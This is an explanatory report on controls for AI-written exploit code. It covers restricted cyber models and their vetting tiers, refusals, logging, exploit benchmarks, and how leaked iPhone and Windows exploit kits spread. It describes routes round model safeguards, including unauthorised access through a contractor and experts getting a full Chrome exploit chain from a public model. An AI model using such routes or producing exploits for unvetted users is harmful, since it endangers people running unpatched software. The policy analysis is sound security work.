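# Controlling AI-Generated Exploit Code After It Leaves the Model

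## Exploits, restricted models and what changes when the code is saved

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to gain control the software's owner never granted. Writing one has long been specialist work. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reported that, in a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 flaws, the median time from finding a flaw to having a fully working exploit was 22 days. By the middle of 2026, the strongest AI models could often do the work in hours. Their developers have responded mainly by limiting who may use those models.

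Restrictions on a model apply when someone asks it for an exploit. Once the model has answered, the exploit is an ordinary computer file, and whoever has the file no longer needs the model. Other controls apply to the file and its spread: rules for storing and sharing it, delays before publication, hidden marks in the code, methods of tracing it to its source, and efforts to contain leaked copies.

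### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose a small company called Larch sells 400 veterinary clinics a booking program that lets pet owners attach a photo to each booking. One evening a pet owner named Priya uploads a damaged photo, and her clinic's booking page goes down. She tries the same photo the next day, and the page goes down again.

Priya has found a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. In *Vulnerability*, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of such flaws, defines the term to include bad configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems as well as programming mistakes.

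Her damaged photo is a proof of concept. It shows that the vulnerability is real but gives her no access to anything. An exploit would be a different photo, one that keeps the page running and sends her the clinic's client list. Exploits can be much harder to produce. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several AI models 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser and asked them to work out the flaws from the fixes. A file counted as a proof of concept if it crashed the unfixed version but not the fixed one. An exploit had to read a secret from a place that the browser's internal barriers should have kept out of reach. Claude Mythos Preview, then the most capable model from the AI developer Anthropic, produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws and exploits for eight. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model, produced proofs of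 concept for 11 and exploits for two.

Larch's program runs in a walled-off part of the clinic's computer, so even a working exploit reaches only the bookings. To get from there to the payroll files, an attacker needs another flaw, in the operating system. An exploit chain is a series of exploits used in sequence to defeat several layers of defence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe one of Anthropic's tests, where the model joined four vulnerabilities into a single attack on a web browser. Real attacks on phones also use long chains. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a review by Google's threat analysts, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) noted that multiple chains found in 2025 used three or more vulnerabilities.

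If someone bundles the chain with a simple control page that picks the right photo for each clinic's version of the program and sends it, the result is an exploit kit. A buyer who understands nothing about photos or operating systems can use it. Criminals have sold kits since about 2006 and have also rented them out.

Priya does none of this. She writes to Larch privately on 1 March and agrees to keep quiet until there is a fix, which is called coordinated disclosure. Larch issues the fix, or patch, on 20 April. Until that day the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the software's maker does not yet have a fix. The word also applies to an exploit for such a flaw. From 20 April it is an n-day, a vulnerability with a public fix that some users have not installed. By the end of the month 250 clinics have the fix. Most of the others will install it later, but one clinic has closed and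 its computer is still running in a back room.

Security professionals disagree about what counts as a zero-day and when it stops being one. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three competing definitions each for a zero-day vulnerability, a zero-day exploit and a zero-day attack. Anthropic uses the term for a flaw unknown to the software's developers, so by that definition Priya's flaw stopped being a zero-day when Larch opened her email on 1 March. Charrier and colleagues count only flaws that attackers used before a public patch, and found 90 in 2025. By that definition, Priya's would never have been one. The date of the fix matters most for judging controls on exploits, because the clinics have nothing to install until then.

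The fix also creates a risk, because anyone can compare Larch's new program with the old one and see which part changed. N-day exploits usually begin this way. The 150 clinics that have not updated by the end of April are in some ways worse off than they were in March, when only Priya and Larch knew about the photo.

### Restricted models

A restricted model is an AI model whose developer offers it, or its security abilities, only to vetted users. OpenAI began moving this way in February 2026 with a pilot scheme, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), that required identity checks for some security work. Anthropic went further on 7 April, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release and offered it to about fifty organisations through the programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later OpenAI limited a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted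 security vendors, organisations and researchers.

Anthropic worried more about exploits than about the finding of flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at turning vulnerabilities into complete attacks was one of the primary reasons for its careful release. Carlini and colleagues had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn a set of Firefox flaws into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. On the same task, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and found a finished exploit in the morning. The company could not easily have left this skill out, because nobody had trained the model specifically to write exploits. The ability came from general gains in coding and reasoning, which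 also made the model better at repairing flaws.

Anthropic therefore restricted Mythos so that defenders could use it first and fix what they could before others had anything like it. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing such dangers, estimated that others would have a similar model in six to eighteen months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. OpenAI's reason for restricting access was narrower. According to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI judged its existing safeguards good enough to release its ordinary models broadly. But it had deliberately trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to refuse less, and such a model needs a smaller group of users whom the company knows more about.

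### When the code becomes a file

A developer can intervene in several ways while a request is passing through its servers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of its Codex programming tool, says the company trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and uses automated monitors to detect suspicious activity and send risky traffic to a model with weaker security skills. A developer can also close an account when a suspicious pattern emerges over days or weeks. All of these measures depend on the developer seeing the request. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to its more permissive models where it keeps no record of what users do, or where users come through another company's platform and OpenAI knows less about who they are and what they intend.

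An exploit artifact is an exploit saved as a file, which works without the model or person that made it. Criminals already have some that seem to have been made with AI. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, reported for the first time a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. A criminal group had planned to use it against many targets at once.

Xiao and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 21 flaws in Microsoft Windows, where it built eight complete exploit chains for $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. Someone else could then copy any of those chains for free, without the skill needed to build it. Once a user has saved an exploit, the price of the model therefore does little to deter others from getting it.

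The file also runs without the model, as the grading in the Windows test shows. The researchers rebuilt each exploit from the code the model had submitted and counted it if the attack worked on a fresh machine that the model had never accessed. An attacker who obtained the same code could also run it after the developer had closed the original account or withdrawn the model. Running the code is only part of an attack, however. Xiao and colleagues point out that finding targets, getting the exploit to them and avoiding detection all take time and resources, and a bare file helps with none of these tasks, though a kit helps with some.

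Someone who holds saved exploit code can pass it to another person without touching any system that the model's developer, the software's maker or a government is watching, so outsiders tend to learn of the transfer late, from attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced one kit of iPhone exploits through three separate sets of users during 2025 but could not establish how it had moved between them. Charrier and colleagues also had only indirect evidence for their view that Chinese-linked espionage groups share exploits. They saw otherwise separate groups using the same flaws, sooner and sooner after the flaws became public. This could also happen if each group were getting faster at writing its own exploits, and the analysts suspect that both are happening.

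Despite these advantages for the holder, a saved exploit works on fewer machines over time, because it depends on a particular flaw and fails on each machine that gets the patch. (The Firefox test did not count exploits that also worked on the fixed version, since they could not have been using the intended flaw.) Attackers have most success within two years of a flaw's disclosure, and the flaw becomes less useful as people patch or replace their systems, according to a government advisory quoted in security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier on Security, 2024).

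Two years is a long time when saved exploit code costs nothing to keep, and the code loses its usefulness much faster on some machines than on others. On Windows machines under Microsoft's automatic update service, which Xiao and colleagues regard as fairly quick, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices, and a forced restart follows only on day 11. The Firefox fixes in their study were public for a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to ordinary users. Medical devices and industrial equipment can wait much longer. Some machines never get the fix, because the maker has dropped the product or gone out of business, or because the operator chooses not to install it. CERT/CC calls a vulnerability that is never fixed a "forever day", and the computer in the closed clinic has one.

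An exploit keeps its full value until somebody else finds the flaw or a fix arrives. RAND put the average life of an undisclosed flaw at 6.9 years. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. The same would have been true of an exploit for any of the rest.

### Six stages, from generation to patching

Restricted models are meant to produce exploits for some users, because a defender often needs one to prove that a flaw is serious or that a fix works. Suppose Larch hires a security tester with access to such a model. Generation happens when she has the model write the malicious photo to check that the April fix stops it. She keeps the photo in a project folder, which is storage, and sends a copy to a colleague, which is sharing. A departing employee then takes the folder, which is a leak because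 a copy has reached someone its holder did not choose. Use begins when that person sends the photo to a clinic. Patching continues throughout, as more clinics install the fix.

| Stage | What happens | Controls that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A person or a model writes the exploit | Access controls on the model; insertion of a watermark |
| Storage | The holder keeps the file | Rules on who may hold it and how they must secure it |
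| Sharing | The holder gives, sells or publishes a copy | Rules on sharing and sale; delayed publication |
| Leak | A copy reaches someone the holder did not choose | Containment of copies; watermark detection; attribution |
| Use | Someone runs the exploit against a system without permission | Detection and blocking of attacks; attribution |
| Patching | The maker issues a fix and users install it | Coordinated disclosure; faster updates |

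The stages can come in a different order, and some exploits skip several of them. A criminal who writes an exploit and uses it the same afternoon skips the leak stage. With an n-day exploit, the product's maker has already released a patch before the exploit is generated, but users still have to install it. CERT/CC's *Terms and Definitions* calls the maker the vendor and whoever has to apply the patch the deployer. A control that speeds up one of them may not speed up the other.

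Some controls also need preparation at one stage to work at a later one. A watermark is a hidden, machine-detectable pattern in code that shows where the code came from. It has to be added when the code is generated, although nobody will look for it until a copy turns up somewhere unexpected. Attribution, which means finding out which model, account, developer or attacker an exploit came from, starts after a leak or an attack but may draw on records that a developer or holder kept long before.

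With delayed publication, by contrast, a later stage affects an earlier one, because the start of sharing depends on the state of patching. The details of the vulnerability stay private for an agreed period, called an embargo. During the embargo, a researcher can publish a hash commitment, a fingerprint of a secret document that later proves the document existed unchanged on the day the fingerprint was published. Carlini and colleagues did this for flaws they could not yet describe, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

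## Limits on who can use the model

Suppose that in December 2026 Larch's tester wants Claude to write the malicious photo for her. Before she can ask for it, Anthropic checks her firm's identity and the kind of work it does. The model or a filter around it can still refuse her request. Anthropic also monitors her account, logs her activity, and can revoke her access. OpenAI's scheme has much the same steps. These steps are all access controls, limits on who may use a model or on what it will do for them.

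### Vetting

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. It began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. In June it let in 150 more organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

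In October Anthropic began granting access by application. *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide for applicants, describes three levels of access. Glasswing's members are moving into the highest, and individual researchers can apply for the lowest. OpenAI has two levels, under the name Daybreak. Both follow the rules of its Trusted Access for Cyber, which began as the February pilot.

| Level | Work it permits | Who may apply |
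|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing hostile software, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |
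| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing hostile software, checking patches | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit development, simulated attacks | Individuals and organisations |

Writing the malicious photo counts as exploit development, so the tester's firm needs Red Team Access. It can qualify with a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public vulnerability catalogue for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a recent report or client reference with the private details removed. Because Larch is a client, the firm also needs a second approval for outside work. That approval lets Larch receive finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed, but not use the model itself. Anthropic aims to decide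 on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has caused delays.

Some firms may fail verification however good their paperwork is. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass the model's abilities on.

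Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the terms for the newest model in the line. Vetted users pay $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, about a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April. All three levels include the model, so an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can apply for it, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Permission to develop exploits starts at the next level, which is closed to individuals.

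OpenAI has been slower to open its newest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that it went first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers on 5 November, and that the rest of that level were to follow over the following weeks. OpenAI does not let customers resell trusted access or build it into products for others, and a purchase does not guarantee approval. Google's Fairwind Program lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without security guardrails.

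### Refusals, logs and withdrawal

By December, Anthropic's restricted and public models were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells it to vetted users as Mythos 5.2 and to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Opus 5.5, an ordinary Anthropic product, scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known flaws when the company switched its safeguards off, compared with 78.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Unvetted users now have access to a capable model and mainly lack permission to use it for risky work, so the safeguards have to prevent misuse by anyone with an account.

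OpenAI has also imposed limits, blocking ordinary users from creating exploits with GPT-6 Astra, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model, which the company released to the public in September, as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

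OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an August test of how often the company's models completed requests for exploit chains and other advanced attack work. The then-public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model, it completed 2.0%, so the model's own training accounted for nearly all the refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offered only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. An earlier specialist model had completed only 57.3%, and the security researchers approved to use it complained.

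Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it keep their data for monitoring. On Mythos models, it keeps the data for 30 days by default, and people review what the automated monitors flag. However, organisations that already had an exemption from data retention can keep it, so some approved users leave no stored record with Anthropic. The company plans to close part of this gap by running its monitors on data that stays in the customer's own cloud storage. OpenAI does not waive data retention just because it has approved a user. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

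Thirty days of logs is enough to spot a suspicious run of requests. But a saved exploit can turn up in an attack a year later, and an investigator trying to trace the code may find that the logs are gone.

Anthropic can cut off an account quickly. It may narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies, and an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses the programme in every workspace until it is back under it. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to any user's conduct. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, during a period of US export controls. Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved.

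### A contractor's access

A developer can vet an organisation well and still not know who is using the organisation's login. In April 2026, people whom Anthropic had not authorised gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor and used it. A company's registration, accreditations and security record show little about the outside staff who can get into its systems. The same problem arises with a developer's own suppliers, who may never be vetted as customers are.

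Anthropic's current rules for Red Team Access restrict who can use the model. An organisation names its testing team when it applies, and may later add only people from that team. Team members must work from company accounts on devices the organisation controls, and the organisation must carry out background checks. If it relies on outside testers, the testing firm must apply separately. Red Team users must also switch off API keys, the passwords that let a program use the model, because anyone who copies a key can use the model too.

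The weak point is that Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it has these protections and mostly takes its word. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key. This makes a stolen password much less useful, but it has a similar limit because it does little to stop a user from willingly letting someone else in.

### What the models can do

Two academic tests from May 2026 measured the skill that Anthropic was restricting. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested AI models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model received the vulnerable code, the patch and a short description. It then had 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. An automatic grader checked for 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses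 inside V8, which in a browser is like controlling an entire tab. The grader used new random values in each run, so a model could not pass by printing an answer it had seen before.

Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues counted 21 because they added a second set of runs, in which the test software prompted the model to use its remaining turns or finish. Public models often crashed V8 but rarely got further. Of these, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained full code execution, on a single flaw, and only when Lee and Brumley ran it through OpenAI's programming tool.

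Mythos Preview's exploits could also be unusually reliable. For one flaw, it wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the approach it used but dismissed it as too complex. Reliability makes a saved exploit more valuable because an attacker may get only one attempt.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 898 tasks from real flaws. Of these, 520 came from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Each model received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into an exploit that could read a protected secret. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had sold to the public, solved 15. The models'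 developers had lifted their safeguards for the test, so the scores measure skill rather than willingness.

The score of 157 out of 898 overstates the danger because Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences for the main comparison, and success fell substantially when they turned them back on. It also understates the danger because they did not count exploits that used a different flaw from the one in the task, which would matter just as much to an attacker. With those included, Mythos Preview obtained the secret 226 times.

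Newer models have scored much higher. Android Central reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI has run its own versions of both tests since at least August, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from May. The perfect score is also partly due to the age of the flaws. Astra scored 39% on a version of the test rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

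Previously unknown flaws are a better test, because a model cannot have been trained on them. With GPT-6 Cyber, researchers found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux exploits could give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Shao reported that the researchers had exploited fewer than a fifth as many Linux flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

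### How much time the limits buy

If other developers soon match a restricted model, restricting it only delays when attackers gain the same skill. Anthropic largely accepts this. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues forecast that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in six to twelve months, between late November 2026 and late May 2027. In one sense this happened in less than three weeks, when Anthropic released Fable 5, its first public model of that class, on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). But Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse, so its release did not enable every user to write exploits.

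Open-weight models are a harder test of the forecast, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot vet these users, see their requests or close their accounts. In May these models were far behind. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from China, solved four of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If the same lag applies to restricted models and to writing exploits, an open-weight model that matches April's Mythos Preview was due in October or November.

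Skilled attackers may not need to wait even that long. In August XBOW, a security firm, used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to join three previously unknown Chrome flaws into a chain that ran code on a Windows computer when the user merely opened a web page. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the work took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who built the chain with AI agents, said a team of four would once have needed six to nine months. Google paid XBOW $250,000, its highest reward for a Chrome exploit.

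The six days came after months of practice. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months. The agents searched Chrome's code and drafted the exploit, while the researchers chose targets, questioned the results and decided which pieces to combine. A criminal gang without such researchers could not count on the same result, and Anthropic had worried in April about users with no security training.

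The case does weaken confidence in refusals. As a security firm, XBOW may have had lighter safeguards than an ordinary customer, but this makes little difference. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed at most 2.0% of advanced requests with or without the outer filters, yet XBOW got a complete exploit chain from six days of work with it. A low completion rate on such a test is weak evidence about what experts can do with a model over a longer project.

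Supporters of access limits usually reply that delaying attackers is useful if people install patches in the meantime. The XBOW chain supports this. Google fixed all three flaws, and the last fix with a confirmed date came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after XBOW finished. The chain no longer works on an updated Chrome, whichever model an attacker has. The 588 previously unknown Linux flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found give defenders a similar but larger opportunity, if maintainers can write the patches and users install them before other models find the same flaws.

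Users would have to install the patches quickly. Axios reported that Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel. Each new model may also need its own delay. The jump in Linux exploits between July and November suggests that a stronger model can find many flaws that defenders missed with the previous one, although the two studies may not have involved the same effort.

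The head start is also uneven. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes it but objects that vetting favours companies with large security budgets. The volunteers who maintain the free software those companies depend on have no such budgets, and automated tools are now finding flaws in their code too. Anthropic has partly addressed this objection. In April it donated $4 million to open-source security groups, and individual maintainers can apply for Defense Access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a later fund, which provides $35 million in free use of Claude for organisations that help maintainers. Free use of a model helps find flaws and draft patches, but someone who knows the software still has to check each one.

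However long the delay lasts, access control affects only who makes exploits with a model and how many they make. It does not control copies of the Linux exploits that researchers have already written with GPT-6 Cyber.

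## How leaked exploit kits have spread

Attackers passed exploits around well before any developer restricted an AI model, and investigators have dated the main steps in three cases. Coruna and DarkSword, two exploit kits for iPhones, spread during 2025 and 2026. The third case, EternalBlue, is a single Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built and an anonymous group published in 2017.

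### Coruna

The Coruna exploit kit contains 23 exploits in five chains. They target iPhones running iOS 13.0 (September 2019) through 17.2.1 (December 2023). The victim only has to open a web page. The kit then checks the phone's model and iOS version and runs the chain that fits.

In February 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group captured parts of one exploit chain that a customer of a surveillance vendor, a company that sells tools for spying on people's devices, had used in an attack. Apple had fixed the flaw behind the captured exploit on 22 January 2024, so even the first known user could use it only against phones that had missed a year of updates.

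That summer the same kit, with exploits identical to those from February, turned up on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of online shops and industrial equipment suppliers. A suspected Russian espionage group, which Google calls UNC6353, was using the sites to attack selected iPhone users in one area.

By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put Coruna on a very large set of fake websites, mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to use an iPhone. These sites attacked iPhone users wherever they were, then searched their phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. In at least one place, the criminals carelessly used a test version of the kit with its code unscrambled, and Google's analysts learned the developers' name for the kit from that copy.

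The estimate of at least 42,000 affected phones comes from iVerify, a phone security company that also investigated the kit. Its chief product officer, Spencer Parker, gave the figure in CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026). The article does not explain how iVerify counted, and iVerify's own announcement that day (iVerify, 2026) gave no number. The estimate is rough, and iVerify sells protection against such attacks. If the figure is about right, the criminals found tens of thousands of victims using exploits for software almost two years out of date.

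### DarkSword

DarkSword chains six vulnerabilities and works on newer phones, running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Several groups had it before the public knew it existed. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), an unidentified group used it in early November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, through a website that imitated Snapchat. Later that month it appeared in Turkey, in attacks Google linked to the Turkish surveillance vendor PARS Defense. By December UNC6353 was using it on hacked Ukrainian websites, as it had used Coruna. In January 2026 another PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia.

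Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all six by the release of iOS 26.3. Google, iVerify and Lookout described the kit publicly on 18 March 2026. By 23 March someone had posted a version of it on GitHub.

In CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*, iVerify co-founder Rocky Cole said he would assume people were using the kit all around the world. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought attackers were very likely exploiting the flaws at scale already. iVerify (2026) had estimated that up to 270 million devices were running affected versions. That estimate covers phones the kit might work on and does not measure how many attackers had reached.

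The first new user that researchers saw after the leak was Star Blizzard, a Russian state group. On 26 March it sent emails posing as invitations from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Its targets included governments, universities, law firms and financial companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian APT Star Blizzard Adopts DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit*. One recipient was the Russian opposition politician Leonid Volkov. The security company Proofpoint had never seen the group target Apple devices before, and Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT TA446 uses DarkSword exploit to target iPhone users* (2026) notes that the group's activity did not overlap with UNC6353's. Proofpoint's automated check of the link led only to a harmless document, probably because the server sent the kit only to iPhones, as The Hacker News (2026) explained. The check is evidence of an attempted attack but does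 not show that any phone was infected.

At least seven unrelated operators, and probably eight, were using the leaked DarkSword kit by the end of July, according to Censys' *What Is DarkSword?* (2026). Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found signs of the kit on 27 servers and 180 web addresses. The most recently identified operator, a Chinese speaker, ran well over a hundred addresses, mostly fake sign-in pages for Amazon's cloud service, so the number of addresses is a poor measure of how many groups have the kit. It also overstates the number of working attacks, since 49 of the 100 addresses Censys tested in April served none of the kit's known core files.

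Later in the year, criminals found ways to reach far more people. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that bought online advertisements and attacked the iPhones of people who tapped on them. Between 12 May and 17 November, Roshan and Stein linked the operation to more than 480 advertising domains, with targets in over 47 countries. Its operators used both Coruna and DarkSword, which they had not written, and chose between them according to the visitor's iOS version.

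On 16 November, a different attack put malicious code on at least 178 popular websites for about 16 hours, according to Cimpanu's *Hackers hijack Optimizely to deliver malware on 178 popular sites* (2026). The attacker had broken into Optimizely, a service that websites use to compare versions of their pages. The code stole payment card details and served Coruna and DarkSword to iPhones. *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (The Hacker News, 2026) names CNN, the BBC and Zoom among the affected sites.

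Smaller campaigns continued too. Abdullahi (2026), in *Fake iPhone Duo Preorders Launch DarkSword Exploit Attempts*, described a fake preorder page for a new phone that tried to hack visitors' phones. Jungco (2026), in *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data*, reported a modified version of the kit that could steal saved passwords and accept further commands remotely.

Some of this would have happened without the GitHub leak. UNC6353 already had DarkSword, and in *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit*, Antoniuk (2026) reported continuing Ukrainian concern in September about attacks through hacked news and government websites. Censys has the clearest evidence of the leak's effect, because the Chinese-speaking operator's files still contained Russian-language comments from the leaked code. The feared wide use happened within months,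 but the observations do not suggest that attackers hacked anything like 270 million phones.

### EternalBlue

The EternalBlue exploit let an attacker take over a Windows computer across a network, with no action by the user. The NSA knew about the underlying flaw for years and used it in its own operations without telling Microsoft, according to iVerify's announcement on Coruna. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit and offered it for sale. Microsoft learned of the flaw and issued a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other NSA tools for anyone to download.

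WannaCry began on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. It was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread between computers by itself. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data, followed on 27 June. It started in Ukraine and spread to international companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The same two governments blamed Russia's military. Later that year, criminals added EternalBlue to Retefe, a program that steals from bank accounts.

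### How the three cases compare

| | Coruna | DarkSword | EternalBlue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known user | Surveillance vendor's customer, February 2025 | Unidentified group, early November 2025 | NSA, years before 2017 |
| Time to later users | Roughly four to six months between sightings | Weeks between early users; three days from the reported leak to Star Blizzard | 28 days from leak to WannaCry; about six more weeks to NotPetya |
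| Patch at the time of the leak | Date of first transfer unknown; patch a year old at first sighting | Yes, for all six flaws | Yes, a month old |
| What later users supplied | Fake websites, theft software | Websites, emails or advertisements; some changes for different iOS versions | Software that spread the attack and damaged or locked files |
| Control over the copies | Nobody regained it | Nobody regained it | Nobody regained it |

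Google's dates for Coruna's spread are approximate because they record when its analysts noticed each group, and UNC6353 may have had the kit for months by then. The dates of the two public leaks are firmer, and new users appeared within days or weeks of each. Kits can also spread quickly in private. At least three separate groups were using DarkSword by December 2025, about a month after Google first saw it and more than three months before it reached GitHub.

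EternalBlue did more damage partly because the flaw it used let one infected computer attack others on the same network, so WannaCry's makers did not have to trick each victim. Coruna and DarkSword work only when someone opens a web page, and their users have had to keep finding new ways to bring people to one. A leaked exploit with this limit will probably spread more slowly than EternalBlue did, even if just as many attackers have a copy.

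Later users of the iPhone kits needed much less skill than the developers. Star Blizzard had no known record of attacking iPhones. In the Censys scans, six of the kit's files, including the main program for stealing data, were the same wherever they appeared. Operators had mostly changed the parts that match an exploit to the phone's iOS version, and one of those files existed in 14 forms. The unidentified group in the Saudi campaign had trouble with this part. Its copy could choose the wrong exploit for a phone, and at first it did not account for iOS 18.7, which had been out for two months. Google's analysts thought someone might have written that code months before the group obtained or used it.

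MoldyRoost's operators were more skilled at advertising than at writing exploits. Code they left exposed on a server in November included a branch for phones patched against DarkSword. On iOS 26.3, that branch called for an exploit file that was missing from the exposed code, so it is unclear whether the attack worked.

Patches existed before both public leaks, but both leaks still led to serious attacks. When DarkSword reached GitHub, up to a quarter of iPhones were still running iOS 18. Some owners disliked the look of iOS 26 or distrusted its AI features, Cole said, and Apple had not yet released similar security updates for people who wanted to stay on iOS 18. Coruna stayed useful even longer, and the November attack through Optimizely used it almost three years after Apple fixed the newest flaw it relied on to get into phones. Old phones were still enough of a problem in December that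 WhatsApp planned to make users of vulnerable iOS versions update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026).

Taking servers offline did not remove the leaked copies from circulation, because someone who loses a server can put the same files on a new one. On 30 July, Censys found seven servers running the same DarkSword control page, five of which had not been running it a week earlier. Another server, in Singapore, had control pages for both Coruna and DarkSword before it went offline, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported.

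### Transfers that nobody has explained

Nobody has publicly established how Coruna got from the surveillance vendor's customer to UNC6353, or how the criminals in China obtained it. Google's analysts suspect a market in second-hand exploits. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) states the company's belief that the kit was leaked or stolen and then resold. Such sales do happen. A US court had recently sentenced a former executive of the defence contractor L3Harris for selling exploits to a Russian broker. But that case doesn't show that Coruna was resold, and the source could have been the customer, the vendor or someone inside either.

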